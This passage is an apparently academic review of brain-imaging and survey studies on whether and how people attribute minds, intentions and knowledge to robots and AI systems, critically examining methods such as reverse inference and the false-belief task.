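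Regions involved in attention and working memory were more active when participants played against the robot than against the random computer. So were parts of the action observation network, which is active when people watch movements. Participants apparently tried harder against the robot, but activity did not detectably rise in the regions most closely tied to thinking about minds. Chaminade and colleagues concluded that people use those regions only to think about mental states, not about the hidden workings of a machine.

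Krach and colleagues say that people model a robot's mind to some degree, and Chaminade and colleagues say that they do not. Their data differ less than their conclusions, because the two studies used different comparisons. Krach and colleagues found a response to the robots by comparing them with pressing buttons, a task with no opponent. Chaminade and colleagues compared the robot with a computer. If the robot and the computer raise brain activity by the same amount, the first comparison will show a response to the robot and the second will not.

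With only 18 participants, Chaminade and colleagues could also have missed a small response to the robot. They suggest that participants may have had different ideas about how an artificial intelligence works. If some thought about the robot's intentions and others thought about its program, averaging brain activity across participants could hide both responses.

### A larger repeat

Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, combined the two designs. They scanned 42 men playing rock-paper-scissors against a woman, a humanoid robot, a machine-like robot and a computer. The machine-like robot had expressive eyes and a forklift instead of arms. Participants were told that both robots played strategically and that the computer played at random.

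As the team had predicted before collecting the data, activity in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides, followed a rising trend from computer to human, mostly because of the human opponent. Neither robot differed significantly from the computer during play in any of the mentalizing regions tested. In the right temporoparietal junction, activity was significantly higher against the human than against the robots, but not significantly higher than against the computer. The trend was still significant in that region, so it is little evidence that activity rose at each step from one opponent to the next.

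The mentalizing regions were also no more active during the games than when participants were resting, even against the human. This need not mean that nobody was mentalizing. People who lie in a scanner with nothing to do often think about other people, so rest is a poor zero point for this network. Demanding tasks also tend to reduce activity in some of these regions. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a 2026 study of 48 people playing rock-paper-scissors against a supposed human, used a better comparison, in which participants chose between three geometric figures. (BOLD is the blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures.)

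Jastrzab and colleagues then swapped the two robots in their ranking, because participants had found the machine-like robot more fun and more competitive than the humanoid. When the machine-like robot lost, it pouted, slammed its forklift on the table and drove round in circles, while the humanoid just lowered its arms. The trend became somewhat stronger with the new order, and the team suggests that how social a robot seems may matter at least as much as how human it looks. They present the analysis as exploratory. They swapped the robots only after seeing the ratings, and the brain responses to the two robots did not differ significantly in the mentalizing regions.

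### A computer that tries to win

Abu-Akel and colleagues argued that comparing human and computer opponents doesn't separate the effect of playing a human from the effect of playing an opponent with a strategy. The human in these games is usually trying to win, while the computer follows simple rules or plays at random, so either difference could explain why people show more brain activity when playing the human. Dennett's intentional stance depends on whether an opponent acts rationally, not on what it is made of.

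To separate the two, they scanned 24 students, mostly women, who believed that they were playing rock-paper-scissors against four opponents:

| | Plays to win | Follows a script |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A professional player | A person who makes moves decided in advance |
| Computer | A program that analyses the participant's strategy | A program that makes moves decided in advance |

All the moves were random again, and participants won about equally often against each opponent. The researchers had the supposed humans miss 3 per cent of their moves to make them more convincing.

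Opponents who played to win produced more activity than scripted ones across much of the mentalizing network, including the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction on both sides. Much of this activity was in areas that had also responded to the false-belief stories. Human opponents produced more activity than computers in a smaller part of the network, which included the right temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex. Abu-Akel and colleagues conclude that the network responds to any opponent people believe to be a thinking entity, and that people also tend to think about a human's mind spontaneously, even when the human is only following a script.

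The comparison between playing to win and following a script pools the human and computer opponents. If the professional player had produced the whole effect, strategy should have mattered more for human opponents than for computers. The researchers found no sign of this in the mentalizing network, but with 24 participants they could have missed it. Directly comparing the computer that played to win with the one that followed a script would give the clearest evidence of whether people mentalize about a machine.

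This experiment shows why a human and a random computer make a poor comparison, but it does not fully resolve the conflict. Chaminade and colleagues had described their robot as playing to win, so by this account it should have produced more activity than the random computer. Perhaps it did, and their study was too small to detect it. Abu-Akel and colleagues also used a different statistical method, which is better at detecting weak activity spread over a wide area.

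The artificial opponent here was a computer program, not a robot, so the experiment cannot show whether a robot's body would have had an additional effect. Brain activity can also differ between thinking about a machine's reasoning and thinking about a person's. In *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ge and Han (2008) had people infer how humans or computers had reasoned, and activity in the precuneus increased only when the reasoning was a human's.

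### Following a robot's eyes

In *Believing androids* (2017), Özdem, Wiese and colleagues kept the robot the same and changed what participants believed about it. Participants saw images of a human-like robot whose eyes moved left or right just before something appeared on one side. Sometimes the robot looked the wrong way. The researchers told participants either that a human controlled the eye movements or that the movements were programmed in advance.

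People responded more slowly and had more brain activity when the robot had looked the wrong way. The increase in activity was greater when they believed a human was controlling the robot's eyes. This effect of belief appeared in the front part of the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, although the paper's title mentions only the right. Belief did not have this effect on response times.

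*Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* cites this robotic-avatar experiment as evidence about mentalizing. The result shows that beliefs about the source of a robot's behaviour affect brain activity, but any intention that participants saw in the eye movements could have been the operator's, so it doesn't show that people attribute intentions to the robot itself.

It is also unclear whether the activity reflects mentalizing. When the robot looks the wrong way, participants have to shift their attention to the other side, which also involves the temporoparietal junction. Participants might have followed the robot's eyes more closely when they thought a person controlled it, and so had more trouble looking elsewhere. This explanation is compatible with the aims of Özdem and colleagues, who were studying how beliefs about minds affect attention.

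### From activity back to thought

Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for reasoning from activity in a region to the mental process behind it. "People who mentalize show activity in the temporoparietal junction" does not imply that people who show activity there are mentalizing, just as "people with flu have a fever" does not imply that everyone with a fever has flu. How good the inference is depends on how often the region is active for other reasons:

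P(mentalizing given activity) = P(activity given mentalizing) × P(mentalizing) ÷ P(activity)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 out of 100 tasks involve mentalizing and that a brain region is active in 40 of those 50. If the region is also active in 5 of the other tasks, then 40 of the 45 tasks that activate it, or 89 per cent, involve mentalizing. If it is instead active in 30 of the other tasks because they require attention, the share falls to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent.

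Abu-Akel and colleagues discuss a proposal to make the inference more precise by dividing the temporoparietal junction into the angular gyrus, which is more involved in social thinking, and the supramarginal gyrus, which lies further forward and is more involved in shifting attention. In their study, human opponents produced more activity than computer opponents only in the angular gyrus, while opponents who played to win produced more activity than scripted ones in both areas. Someone who thinks an opponent is adapting to their moves probably pays closer attention, so part of the effect of playing to win may not be mentalizing. By the same division, the effect Özdem and colleagues found in the front part of the junction looks more like attention.

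Comparing the activity with the response to false-belief stories also helps, because it shows that the same area can respond differently to beliefs and photographs, though it cannot show that the area does the same job during a game. Krach and colleagues suggest that some of the activity in their study came from participants imagining their partners pressing the buttons.

The problem also arises outside the mentalizing network. Abu-Akel and colleagues found that an area at the front of the brain, the left frontal pole, was more active for a computer that played to win and a human who followed a script than for a computer that followed a script and a human who played to win. They suggest that participants had to suppress their usual assumption that humans have intentions and computers don't. But they infer this from the area's role in other studies of self-control, and they also mention that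 participants may have been suppressing an urge to copy their opponent's last move.

A more specific prediction can make reverse inference safer. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) used artificial opponents that reasoned at different depths, from making simple choices to anticipating how the other player would reason. The researchers modelled how participants' estimates of an opponent's sophistication changed during the game, and found a brain network whose activity tracked those changes. General attention explains this tracking less easily than it explains a difference in activity between two opponents. However, the opponents were built to pass for humans, so it is still unclear whether the same network tracks how clever people think a robot is.

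### Conversations in the scanner

In *Brain activity during reciprocal social interaction investigated using conversational robots* (2019), Rauchbauer, Nazarian and colleagues scanned 21 people during one-minute live conversations, some with a person and others with a robotic head. The participants thought they were discussing images for an advertising campaign. They also believed that the robot was autonomous, but their human conversation partner was secretly choosing what it said.

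The temporoparietal junction was more active when participants talked to the person, as were the hypothalamus and amygdala, which the team associates with the motivation to be sociable. The team had expected the same difference in the medial prefrontal cortex but did not find it. *Brain Mapping with MRI*, a re-analysis of the data, confirmed the result for the temporoparietal junction but not for the hypothalamus or amygdala.

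Spatola and Chaminade (2022) used the same recordings in *Precuneus brain response changes differently during human–robot and human–human dyadic social interaction*. They found that activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, next to the precuneus, increased over repeated conversations with the person but not with the robot. They interpret this as a sign of a growing social bond, but that is another reverse inference, and people might just have had more to talk about with the person.

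The person and the robot behaved differently from each other, unlike the opponents in the games. The robot had a limited set of remarks, and it also looked and sounded different. *Investigating Conversational Dynamics in Human-Robot Interaction with fMRI* reports that even the auditory cortex responded more when participants listened to the robot than to the person. The differences in the mentalizing network could therefore come from what participants believed about the robot, what it said or how dull it was to talk to.

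Because a language model can plausibly pass for a person, researchers can use one to hold the conversation constant. Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes work in preparation in which 23 people each had 40 spoken conversations in a scanner. The partner was labeled as a human or an AI, but it was always the same AI. Participants rated the conversations as better and felt more connected to their partner when it was labeled as human. Metzgar presents separate brain maps for the two labels but doesn't name the regions that differ. Once published, the results should show more clearly whether believing that a chatbot is a person is enough to engage the mentalizing network.

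Few other imaging studies have had people talk to a language model, and not all of them concern mentalizing. For example, *Lower engagement of cognitive control, attention, modulation networks and lower creativity* compared 15 children with 16 adults as they talked to ChatGPT, focusing on attention, self-control and creativity.

*Reduced engagement within social brain architecture* (2026), a meta-analysis of many kinds of fMRI studies, found that people's social brain regions respond less to artificial agents than to humans. It pooled the locations where studies reported a difference, which shows where the brain responds more to humans, but not how strongly it responds to machines. The weaker response to machines could mean that people mentalize about them a little, or that only some people do.

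Metzgar cites a study by Wei and colleagues in which the mentalizing network responded differently to text by chatbots and by humans, even though participants could not tell which was which. The difference therefore probably came from the writing itself. This is a problem for researchers who want to use scans to find out what people believe about a machine's mind, because it suggests that the network can respond differently to a machine without any difference in belief.

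## Brain activity when people watch robots act

People watching a robot may only need to work out what it is doing, so they may have less reason to wonder what it is thinking than people playing against it.

Suppose someone sees a robot's hand close around a hammer. They can tell just by looking that the movement is a grasp and that its goal is to pick up the hammer. To say that the robot wants to hang a picture, or thinks a nail is loose, they have to infer a mental state that the movement alone does not reveal. Arioli and Canessa (2019) arrange action, goal and intention in a similar hierarchy and contrast two brain networks that help people understand them.

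The action observation network is active when people watch others move. It includes premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, parts of parietal cortex, which help guide the hand, and occipitotemporal areas, which process what people see. In monkeys, some premotor and parietal neurons, called mirror neurons, fire when the monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it. Many researchers think that people recognise actions by simulating them in a similar way. The mentalizing network, by contrast, responds even when there is no movement to watch, for example to stories about false beliefs.

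Some researchers think the first network also processes other people's intentions. In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, 23 people watched a hand grasp something, either against an empty background or among objects that suggested drinking or cleaning up. Premotor areas were more active when the setting suggested what the person would do next. The paper concludes that these areas help people understand intentions, but it counts inferring "a forthcoming new goal" as ascribing an intention. People can predict a next step without attributing a mind to anything, as when they expect a washing machine to spin after rinsing.

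The action observation network also responds to things that nobody credits with a mind. *Robotic movement preferentially engages the action observation network* (Cross, Liepelt and colleagues, 2011) lists scrolling arrows among the examples from earlier research. Activity in this network is therefore particularly weak evidence that someone has attributed a mental state to a robot.

### Robot hands and robot dancing

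The first imaging experiment to compare a human hand with a robotic one found that left premotor cortex responded more strongly to the human hand. The researchers concluded that this area mirrors only biological actions. According to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a 2016 review, later fMRI studies contradicted this conclusion, finding premotor and parietal responses to both. *How attitudes generated by humanoid robots shape human brain activity* (2020) also reports very similar brain activity when people watched actions by a human and by the robot iCub.

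A robot usually differs from a person in both looks and movement, and Cross and colleagues separated the two. In their first experiment, 22 people watched silent videos of a professional break-dancer, who danced either freely or in the stiff style known as "dancing the robot". Watching the stiff dancing produced more activity in premotor, parietal and temporal regions than watching the free dancing.

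In the second experiment, another 23 people watched the same dancer and a Lego action figure. The researchers had posed the figure about 200 times for each video so that it copied the dancer frame by frame. The stiff style again produced more activity in the network, whether the man or the toy was dancing.

The network's activity more plausibly reflects prediction error than how much of a mind people see, since the latter would mean that they see more of a mind in a man when he imitates a robot. On the prediction-error account, people constantly predict how a movement will continue, and the network responds more when they are wrong, as they often will be about an unfamiliar way of moving. The amount of movement is unlikely to explain the results, because the free dancing contained more of it and the researchers adjusted for the difference. Memorising unfamiliar moves may also have increased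 the activity, because participants had to recognise short clips from the videos, but they recognised clips of both styles about equally well.

It is less clear whether participants found the stiff dancing harder to imitate. Cross and colleagues report in the accepted manuscript that they did, but the averages suggest the opposite. On a scale where 7 meant "I could reproduce that dance perfectly right now", participants rated the stiff dances 4.61 on average and the free ones 4.13. If the scale and the averages are right, participants thought the stiff dances were easier. The results would then fit earlier findings that the network responds more to movements people think they can perform, although Cross and colleagues believed they had contradicted those findings.

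In the second experiment, the left temporoparietal junction, a region associated with mentalizing, was more active when style and figure matched (the man dancing freely, the toy dancing stiffly) than when they clashed. Cross and colleagues suggest that it was responding to the match. They did not ask participants in either experiment what they thought the dancers wanted or believed.

### Reaching for tools and food

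Kupferberg, Iacoboni and colleagues (2018), in *Fronto-parietal coding of goal-directed actions performed by artificial agents*, examined more directly whether people see goals in a robot's actions. They first scanned the brains of 20 people picking up tools and food, to find the regions involved in performing these actions. Months later, the same people watched videos of a man and a humanoid robot grasping or pointing at similar objects. After each action, they pressed a button to say whether its goal was clear. They judged the goal clear for 93 per cent of the human's actions and 91 per cent of the robot's.

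Premotor and parietal regions were more active when people watched a human or a robot reach for or point at a tool than when the object was food. This difference did not detectably depend on whether the agent was human or robot (p = 0.21 or higher in every region tested). Kupferberg and colleagues conclude that people use the same brain networks to attribute goals to robots as to humans.

Participants' written answers afterwards weaken this conclusion. All 20 thought the man who picked up food was going to eat it, but only seven thought the same of the robot, while the other 13 thought it would give the food to someone. Most participants had therefore attributed different goals to the man and the robot, yet the difference in brain activity between tools and food looked similar for both. We would expect this if the activity depended mainly on the object. Seeing a hand reach for a screwdriver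 may bring to mind how people use screwdrivers, whether the hand is a person's or a robot's.

Kupferberg and colleagues reply that merely seeing a tool cannot explain the result, because both kinds of object were on the table throughout. But participants probably paid more attention to the object the agent was reaching for. The researchers also compared the people who thought the robot would eat with those who thought it would share. They found no difference in brain activity, but with groups of seven and 13, they could easily have missed one.

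Watching the robot grasp objects produced more parietal activity than watching the man do so, but watching it point did not, and neither did still images of it. The robot's joints forced it to grasp objects from above, and eight participants said its movements looked unnatural. These findings fit the prediction-error account better than the idea that people saw more purpose in the robot.

The researchers asked participants to guess the agents' goals but told them that not every action needed to have one. The 91 per cent measures how readily people can find a goal for a robot when asked, not how often they would do so unprompted. The figure also includes people who said a robot was going to eat. They may have been playing along, or answering from habit based on what people do with food.

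### When a reach misses

An observer can describe a hand picking up a cup without thinking about what the agent wanted, because the result and the goal are the same. If the hand misses the cup, the observer has to separate what happened from what the agent was trying to do.

In *Exploring the neural correlates of goal-directed action and intention understanding* (Carter, Hodgins and Rakison, 2011), participants watched animated characters reach for one of two objects. The character picked up the object, missed it, or changed course and took the other one. The four characters were a human, a humanoid robot, a stack of boxes with an arm, and a mechanical claw. All except the claw moved in the same human-like way.

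The right posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region near the temporoparietal junction that responds to body movements, was more active when the human or the humanoid robot missed or switched targets than when they got the object they first reached for. The boxes did not produce this pattern, even though their arm moved just like the human's, so the character's appearance also mattered. Medial frontal areas, which overlap with the mentalizing network, were most active for the human, followed by the robot.

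This is better evidence of mental-state inference than a response to a successful grasp, but it is still indirect, because a miss is also more surprising than a success. People may expect a human-shaped body to be good at picking things up and have no particular expectations of a stack of boxes. If so, only the human and the humanoid would surprise them by missing.

### Hugs and marriage proposals

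Wang and Quadflieg (2015), in *In our own image*, used scenes that people normally explain by what someone feels or wants. They took 40 photographs of two people interacting, for example hugging, giving directions or proposing marriage. In a second version of each photograph, the small humanoid robot Nao replaced one of the people, in the same pose and similar clothes. In the scanner, 26 participants saw both versions and decided whether one character was helping the other. The researchers located each person's mentalizing regions with false-belief stories, as Abu-Akel and colleagues did.

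Both kinds of scene activated the mentalizing network. The left temporoparietal junction was more active for scenes with two humans (p = 0.035), while the precuneus (p = 0.028) and the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.026) were more active for scenes with a robot. The study tested seven mentalizing regions, and none of these differences would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. A whole-brain analysis that did include a correction found the same three differences, but it used data from the same 26 people.

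Wang and Quadflieg suggest that participants inferred particular thoughts and feelings when they looked at two humans, but relied more on scripts when one character was a robot. A script is general knowledge of how a situation usually goes. For example, someone who knows what happens in a marriage proposal can recognise one from a kneeling figure holding a ring, without considering what the figure feels. Scripts would let people make sense of a robot's social behaviour while attributing few mental states to it. However, this explanation is another reverse inference, and the experiment did not test whether participants used scripts.

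Participants' ratings after the scan are consistent with this idea but do not confirm it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the robots' capacity for emotion at 3.7 on average, compared with 6.2 for the humans the robots had replaced. The gap for intelligence was smaller (4.3 against 5.5). The lower medial prefrontal cortex was more active for robot scenes that a participant found eerie, and part of the precuneus was more active for those they found believable. Neither region was more active when the robot seemed more intelligent or emotional, so more activity in the mentalizing network did not mean that people saw more of a mind in the robot.

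The robot scenes were also less familiar than the scenes between humans, which could explain much of the difference in viewers' responses. Hardly anyone has seen a robot propose marriage, for example. Wang and Quadflieg suggest including unusual scenes between humans to separate the effect of the robot from that of unfamiliarity. They also note that Nao's face gave viewers less information, and brain regions that respond to faces were indeed less active for the robot scenes.

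Every robot scene also contained a human, and the scans cannot show which of the two a participant was thinking about. For example, someone who sees a robot propose to a woman may well wonder what the woman is thinking.

### A robot that looks like a lamp

Nao has a face, arms and legs. In the preprint *Neural Correlates of Perceiving Animacy in Robotic Objects*, Yizhar, Maimon and colleagues (2024) instead studied a small robot that looks like a desk lamp and moves in ways modelled on living creatures. Thirteen people watched videos of it leaning towards them, towards a plant or somewhere in between. The researchers called it an "object" and did not tell participants it was a robot.

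Watching the robot's gestures produced activity across the action observation network and in several areas associated with social perception. But the study compared this activity only with rest, and a video of almost anything moving would produce more activity than a blank screen in some of these areas. Without a comparison to a human or to an ordinary lamp moving at random, the study cannot show that people responded to the robot as a social agent.

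Afterwards, participants rated how animate the robot seemed, on items such as whether it was artificial or lifelike. Those who gave higher ratings had shown more activity in parts of the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps people tell faces, animals and objects apart. The strongest correlation was 0.72, but with only 13 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9.

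People who watched the videos more attentively might both show more activity in visual areas and see the robot as more alive. Seeing something as alive is also different from attributing beliefs or intentions to it. For example, few people explain a jellyfish's movements by what it thinks, though they see it as alive.

### Brain activity before the robot appears

Bossi, Willemse and colleagues (2020), in *The human brain reveals resting state activity patterns*, looked for differences between people that exist before they see a robot. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG locates activity less precisely than fMRI but tracks it millisecond by millisecond. Researchers usually divide the signal into frequency bands, including beta (roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second) and gamma (above that).

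The team recorded the brain activity of 52 people as they relaxed and let their minds wander. Participants learned only afterwards that their task was to choose between mental and mechanical descriptions of iCub, as in the questionnaire by Marchesi and colleagues. *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot*, a summary by the team's institute, IIT, gives "iCub wants to draw something" and "iCub optimizes grip for small objects" as examples. Beta activity at rest differed between people who later leaned towards mental descriptions and those who leaned towards mechanical ones. Gamma activity while participants chose also differed with the kind of description.

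Because the resting recording came first, the choices cannot have caused the difference in beta activity. But something else could have influenced both, such as a lasting habit of thinking about other people or how alert someone felt that day, so the result does not show that beta activity makes people see intentions in robots. Bossi and colleagues point out that the pattern resembles activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that are active at rest and overlap with the mentalizing network. This resemblance does not show what participants were thinking about while they rested.

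A difference between groups may also be little help in predicting what one person will say. Suppose the average beta activity of two equally large groups differs by half a standard deviation. Someone who guessed each person's leaning from whether their activity was above or below the midpoint between the two averages would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. To find out how well EEG predicts people's choices, researchers have to set a rule using one sample and test it on new people.

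A later study, *Type of Education Affects Individuals’ Adoption* (2023), compared therapists with roboticists. The therapists chose mental descriptions of a robot more often and had higher resting activity in the gamma band, whereas the earlier marker was in the beta band. The paper concludes that an education promoting mentalizing makes people more likely to attribute intentions to robots. But people who already like thinking about minds may be more likely to become therapists.

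These differences between people matter because studies of people watching robots mostly report averages. On average, a robot's actions can engage brain regions that people use to infer mental states, though less strongly than a human's actions or in a different pattern. The response also depends on the robot's shape and the scene. Researchers could give viewers the iCub questionnaire before scanning them to test whether people who prefer mental descriptions also show more activity in those regions when they watch a robot reach for something and miss.

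## Whether people mean it literally

Most people who read about Ken, the robot receptionist, said that he lied. Most who read that Jarvis, the farm robot, knew about the pollution agreed that he "knew". Yet people give machines in general low ratings for having a mind, and many say that robots have none. They may not mean what they say about Ken and Jarvis literally, or they may think that something can know and lie without having much of a mind.

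### How much mind people see in machines

Psychologists measure mind perception by asking people what an entity is capable of. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked about 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and found two dimensions in the answers. Agency is about how well something can plan and act, while experience is about what it can sense and feel. People placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but about level with a dead person on experience.

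Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, used the same two dimensions to compare 14 AI systems with 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each of the 975 American participants saw 13 of the 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. They rated from 0 to 100 how capable each entity was of making plans and exercising self-control (agency) and of feeling pain and pleasure (experience).

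Cicero, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest agency rating of the AIs. Its average was 39, which did not differ significantly from the rating for a chicken, while an adult human scored 94. The AIs' ratings for experience were much lower. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the highest of these at 17, and ChatGPT's rating did not differ significantly from a rock's.

People who give Cicero a low agency rating might still be happy to say that it knew its opponent was bluffing, even though the two seem hard to reconcile. Cicero's rating did not differ significantly from a human toddler's, and an ant scored higher than any AI. Toddlers presumably scored low because they are bad at planning and self-control, and nobody would conclude that a toddler knows nothing. Stuart and Kneer note that capacities such as planning are not themselves mental states, though people would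 naturally associate the two.

Across the AIs as a whole, people held an AI more responsible when they saw more agency or experience in it, but ratings of responsibility did not simply follow ratings of mind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored 55 on a measure that combined how wrong it would be for it to harm someone with how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible. This was higher than any other AI and about the same as a chimpanzee. Cicero scored relatively low, even though it was described as able to "use deceptive strategies".

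The results also depend on how researchers ask. In a national survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10 per cent of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning that it could have positive and negative experiences. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a graded scale, and about two thirds chose a rating above the lowest. Someone who is almost sure that ChatGPT feels nothing could answer "no" in the first survey and still choose a rating above the lowest in the second.

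There is no standard questionnaire that would settle whether people mean it literally when they attribute mental states to AI and robots. Most scales measure mental-state attribution as part of a broader tendency to see human qualities in things, which people can have without attributing a mind to anything.

### What a five-minute video changes

A short video should have little effect on people's views about machine minds if those views are firm. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested this with 470 Americans who had no specialist knowledge of AI. Participants watched one of three videos or none. The machine video explained that language models generate text by predicting the next word. The tool video showed what people can use them for, and the companion video presented them as social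 partners that might connect with their users.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The team grouped the capacities into three kinds, based on which ones people rated similarly.

| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

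The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. It mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. They may still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

People who watched the machine video, which explained that a language model predicts the next word, attributed about as much of a mind to the model as people who watched nothing. They may have known this already, or they may see no conflict between predicting words and, for example, remembering things. The Italian students whose iCub scores rose after a lecture on robots also seemed to see no such conflict.

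Chen and colleagues found the same effect of the companion video nine months later, in a new sample of 604 people. This time, participants also answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. People who rated language models after using Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not used it yet, whether they had watched the companion video (5.41 against 5.83) or the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). The researchers suggest that familiarity weakens the effect of such messages. But Theta was designed to give wrong or inconsistent answers three quarters of the time, so participants may have been unimpressed by it. By contrast, in a study that Ladak and colleagues describe, people saw more of a mind in ChatGPT after reading its responses to three prompts.

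The videos made little difference to how often participants accepted Theta's answers, except that those who had watched the machine video relied less on inconsistent answers. The companion video may still have changed participants' real beliefs, because someone who comes to think that a language model has feelings has no particular reason to trust it more about scuba diving.

In every group, people gave language models far higher ratings for cognitive capacities than for emotions or bodily sensations. The video moved the ratings up and down but did not change this order. When people say that a machine knows something, most do not seem to mean that it also feels emotions or sensations.

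### Treating a robot as a thinker and denying it a mind

In an experiment by Banks (2020), cited by Stuart and Kneer, participants took five tests of whether they inferred mental states in a human or one of three robots. The tests included recognising a white lie, reading emotion from a face and predicting what someone with a false belief would do. When the social cues were similar, participants responded to the robots much as they did to the human. But when Banks asked directly whether the robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no, and participants' answers were unrelated to how they had responded in the tests.

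People can pass some of these tests without believing that the robot has a mental state. For example, people recognise a smiley face as happy without thinking that the drawing feels anything. In some of the tests, only 10 to 20 per cent of participants explained the agent's intentions in mental terms, and about as few explained its facial expressions by an emotion. The results for the robots and the human may therefore have been similar partly because participants said little about anyone's mind.

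It is also unclear what people deny when they say a robot has no mind. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) combined six studies in which 967 people in total saw or interacted with the same humanoid robot. Participants rated the robot's capacities and then said whether it had a mind. Those who thought it could feel emotions were more likely to say yes. Ratings of basic abilities, such as perceiving and acting, were at most weakly related to the answer, and ratings of social and moral abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not significantly predict it.

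This would explain much of the puzzle, because people who take "Does it have a mind?" to be largely a question about feelings can answer no and still think the robot knows where the manager is. However, the link was only moderate. The data are also correlational, so people who had already decided the robot had a mind may have been more willing to credit it with emotions.

People may have other reasons to say no when asked directly whether a robot has a mind. Koban and Banks describe research in which people distinguished humans from machines by their origin, naturalness or soul. A robot cannot meet these criteria, however clever it is. People may also be embarrassed to admit they have just treated a machine as a social partner. If so, direct questions underestimate how many people see a mind in a robot.

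### When the robot has a false belief

In the false-belief task, an object moves without the agent's knowledge. Researchers can use the task to test what people think a robot believes without asking them about minds. Adults normally find it easy when the agent is a person, but *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) reports that not all of them pass when the agent is a robot.

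A larger experiment suggests that this finding has an explanation other than some people refusing to attribute beliefs to robots. In *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020), people watched videos of a humanoid robot with two baskets in front of it, one of which contained a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. When the experimenter asked the robot where the ball was, an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before the robot pointed.

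When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked ahead expected the robot to point to the ball's old location. They apparently assumed it could not see through the curtain. With a transparent shower curtain, a person would have seen the ball move, but four of ten still expected the robot to point to the old location. These numbers are small because most participants did not look at either arm in time, but people seemed unsure what the robot could see.

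In another experiment, the robot behaved as if it could see through the opaque curtain or could not see through the transparent one. Participants predicted its first response correctly 26 per cent of the time, but got 64 per cent right on the second trial and about 70 per cent after that. People told in advance what the robot could see or hear were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who were not told, but the difference was not statistically significant.

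An adult who "fails" the task with a robot may therefore still be attributing a belief to it, but a true one that it got through some unfamiliar sensor. Children may be less likely to think of such sensors. In *Theory of Robot Mind* (2019), most of a group of 20 typically developing children aged five to seven correctly attributed a false belief to a robot.

Passing the task does not show that people think the robot literally believes anything, either. To predict where it will point, they only need to work out what information it has. They could do the same for a map app whose data is missing a road closure.

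### Two slippery slopes

Stuart and Kneer designed part of the fertilizer experiment to test whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot knew something. They suspected that people come to blame robots through the intentional stance, which means predicting behaviour from goals and beliefs. Jarvis is trying to increase the harvest, so it is natural to predict his behaviour this way. But people also use beliefs and desires to decide who deserves blame, so once they think of Jarvis in these terms, they may start to treat him as a moral agent.

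The slippery slope hypothesis has a moderate and a strong version. In the moderate version, people quickly and automatically talk about what Jarvis knew and blame him for it, but they do not think that a robot has full-blown mental states, and they will take the attribution back once they stop to think. In the strong version, the intentional stance leads people to attribute real knowledge to Jarvis, consciously and in earnest, so they would have no reason to switch to a more cautious description.

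Both versions treat blaming a robot as a mistake, because Stuart and Kneer assume machines do not yet have minds. They also mention an alternative that involves no slide. People may see robots as partial moral agents, as they do children, and judge them accordingly.

### "Knew" and three alternatives

To separate the two versions, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again, followed by four statements on one screen:

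- Jarvis knew he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis had information that he'd pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis was aware that he'd pollute the groundwater.

Participants rated their agreement with each wording from 1 to 7. If they meant only loosely that the robot knew something, they should have preferred the scare quotes or "had information" for the robot but not for the human. This would have appeared as a statistical interaction between wording and agent type.

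The wording made a small difference overall (p = 0.006, effect size 0.015), but that difference did not detectably vary between the robot, the company and the human (p = 0.390, partial eta squared 0.004). Stuart and Kneer conclude that participants were unwilling to treat the robot's knowledge as only a metaphor, which supports the strong version.

On average, participants rated the statement that a robot "knew" something no lower than the others. They could have rated it lower if they felt uneasy about saying it, so the result is evidence against such unease. But it falls far short of showing that they believed the statement literally.

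The main problem is that participants did not have to choose between the statements. Someone who knows that a fertilizer pollutes also has information that it does, so participants could accept both the first statement and the weaker third one. Accepting the first therefore doesn't show that they would have refused to settle for the third. Participants had also rated an almost identical statement about what Jarvis "knew" on the previous screen, and may have wanted to be consistent.

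"Was aware" sounds, if anything, closer to consciousness than "knew". Participants accepted the phrase for the robot, but they may not have meant it literally, since people also say that a phone is aware of its location.

It is doubtful that the scare quotes worked as intended. They are odd when applied to a human who plainly knows something, because they suggest that he doesn't really know it. Participants who read them this way should have objected to them more for the human than for the robot, which would also have produced an interaction. Perhaps many participants ignored the quotation marks or took them as emphasis.

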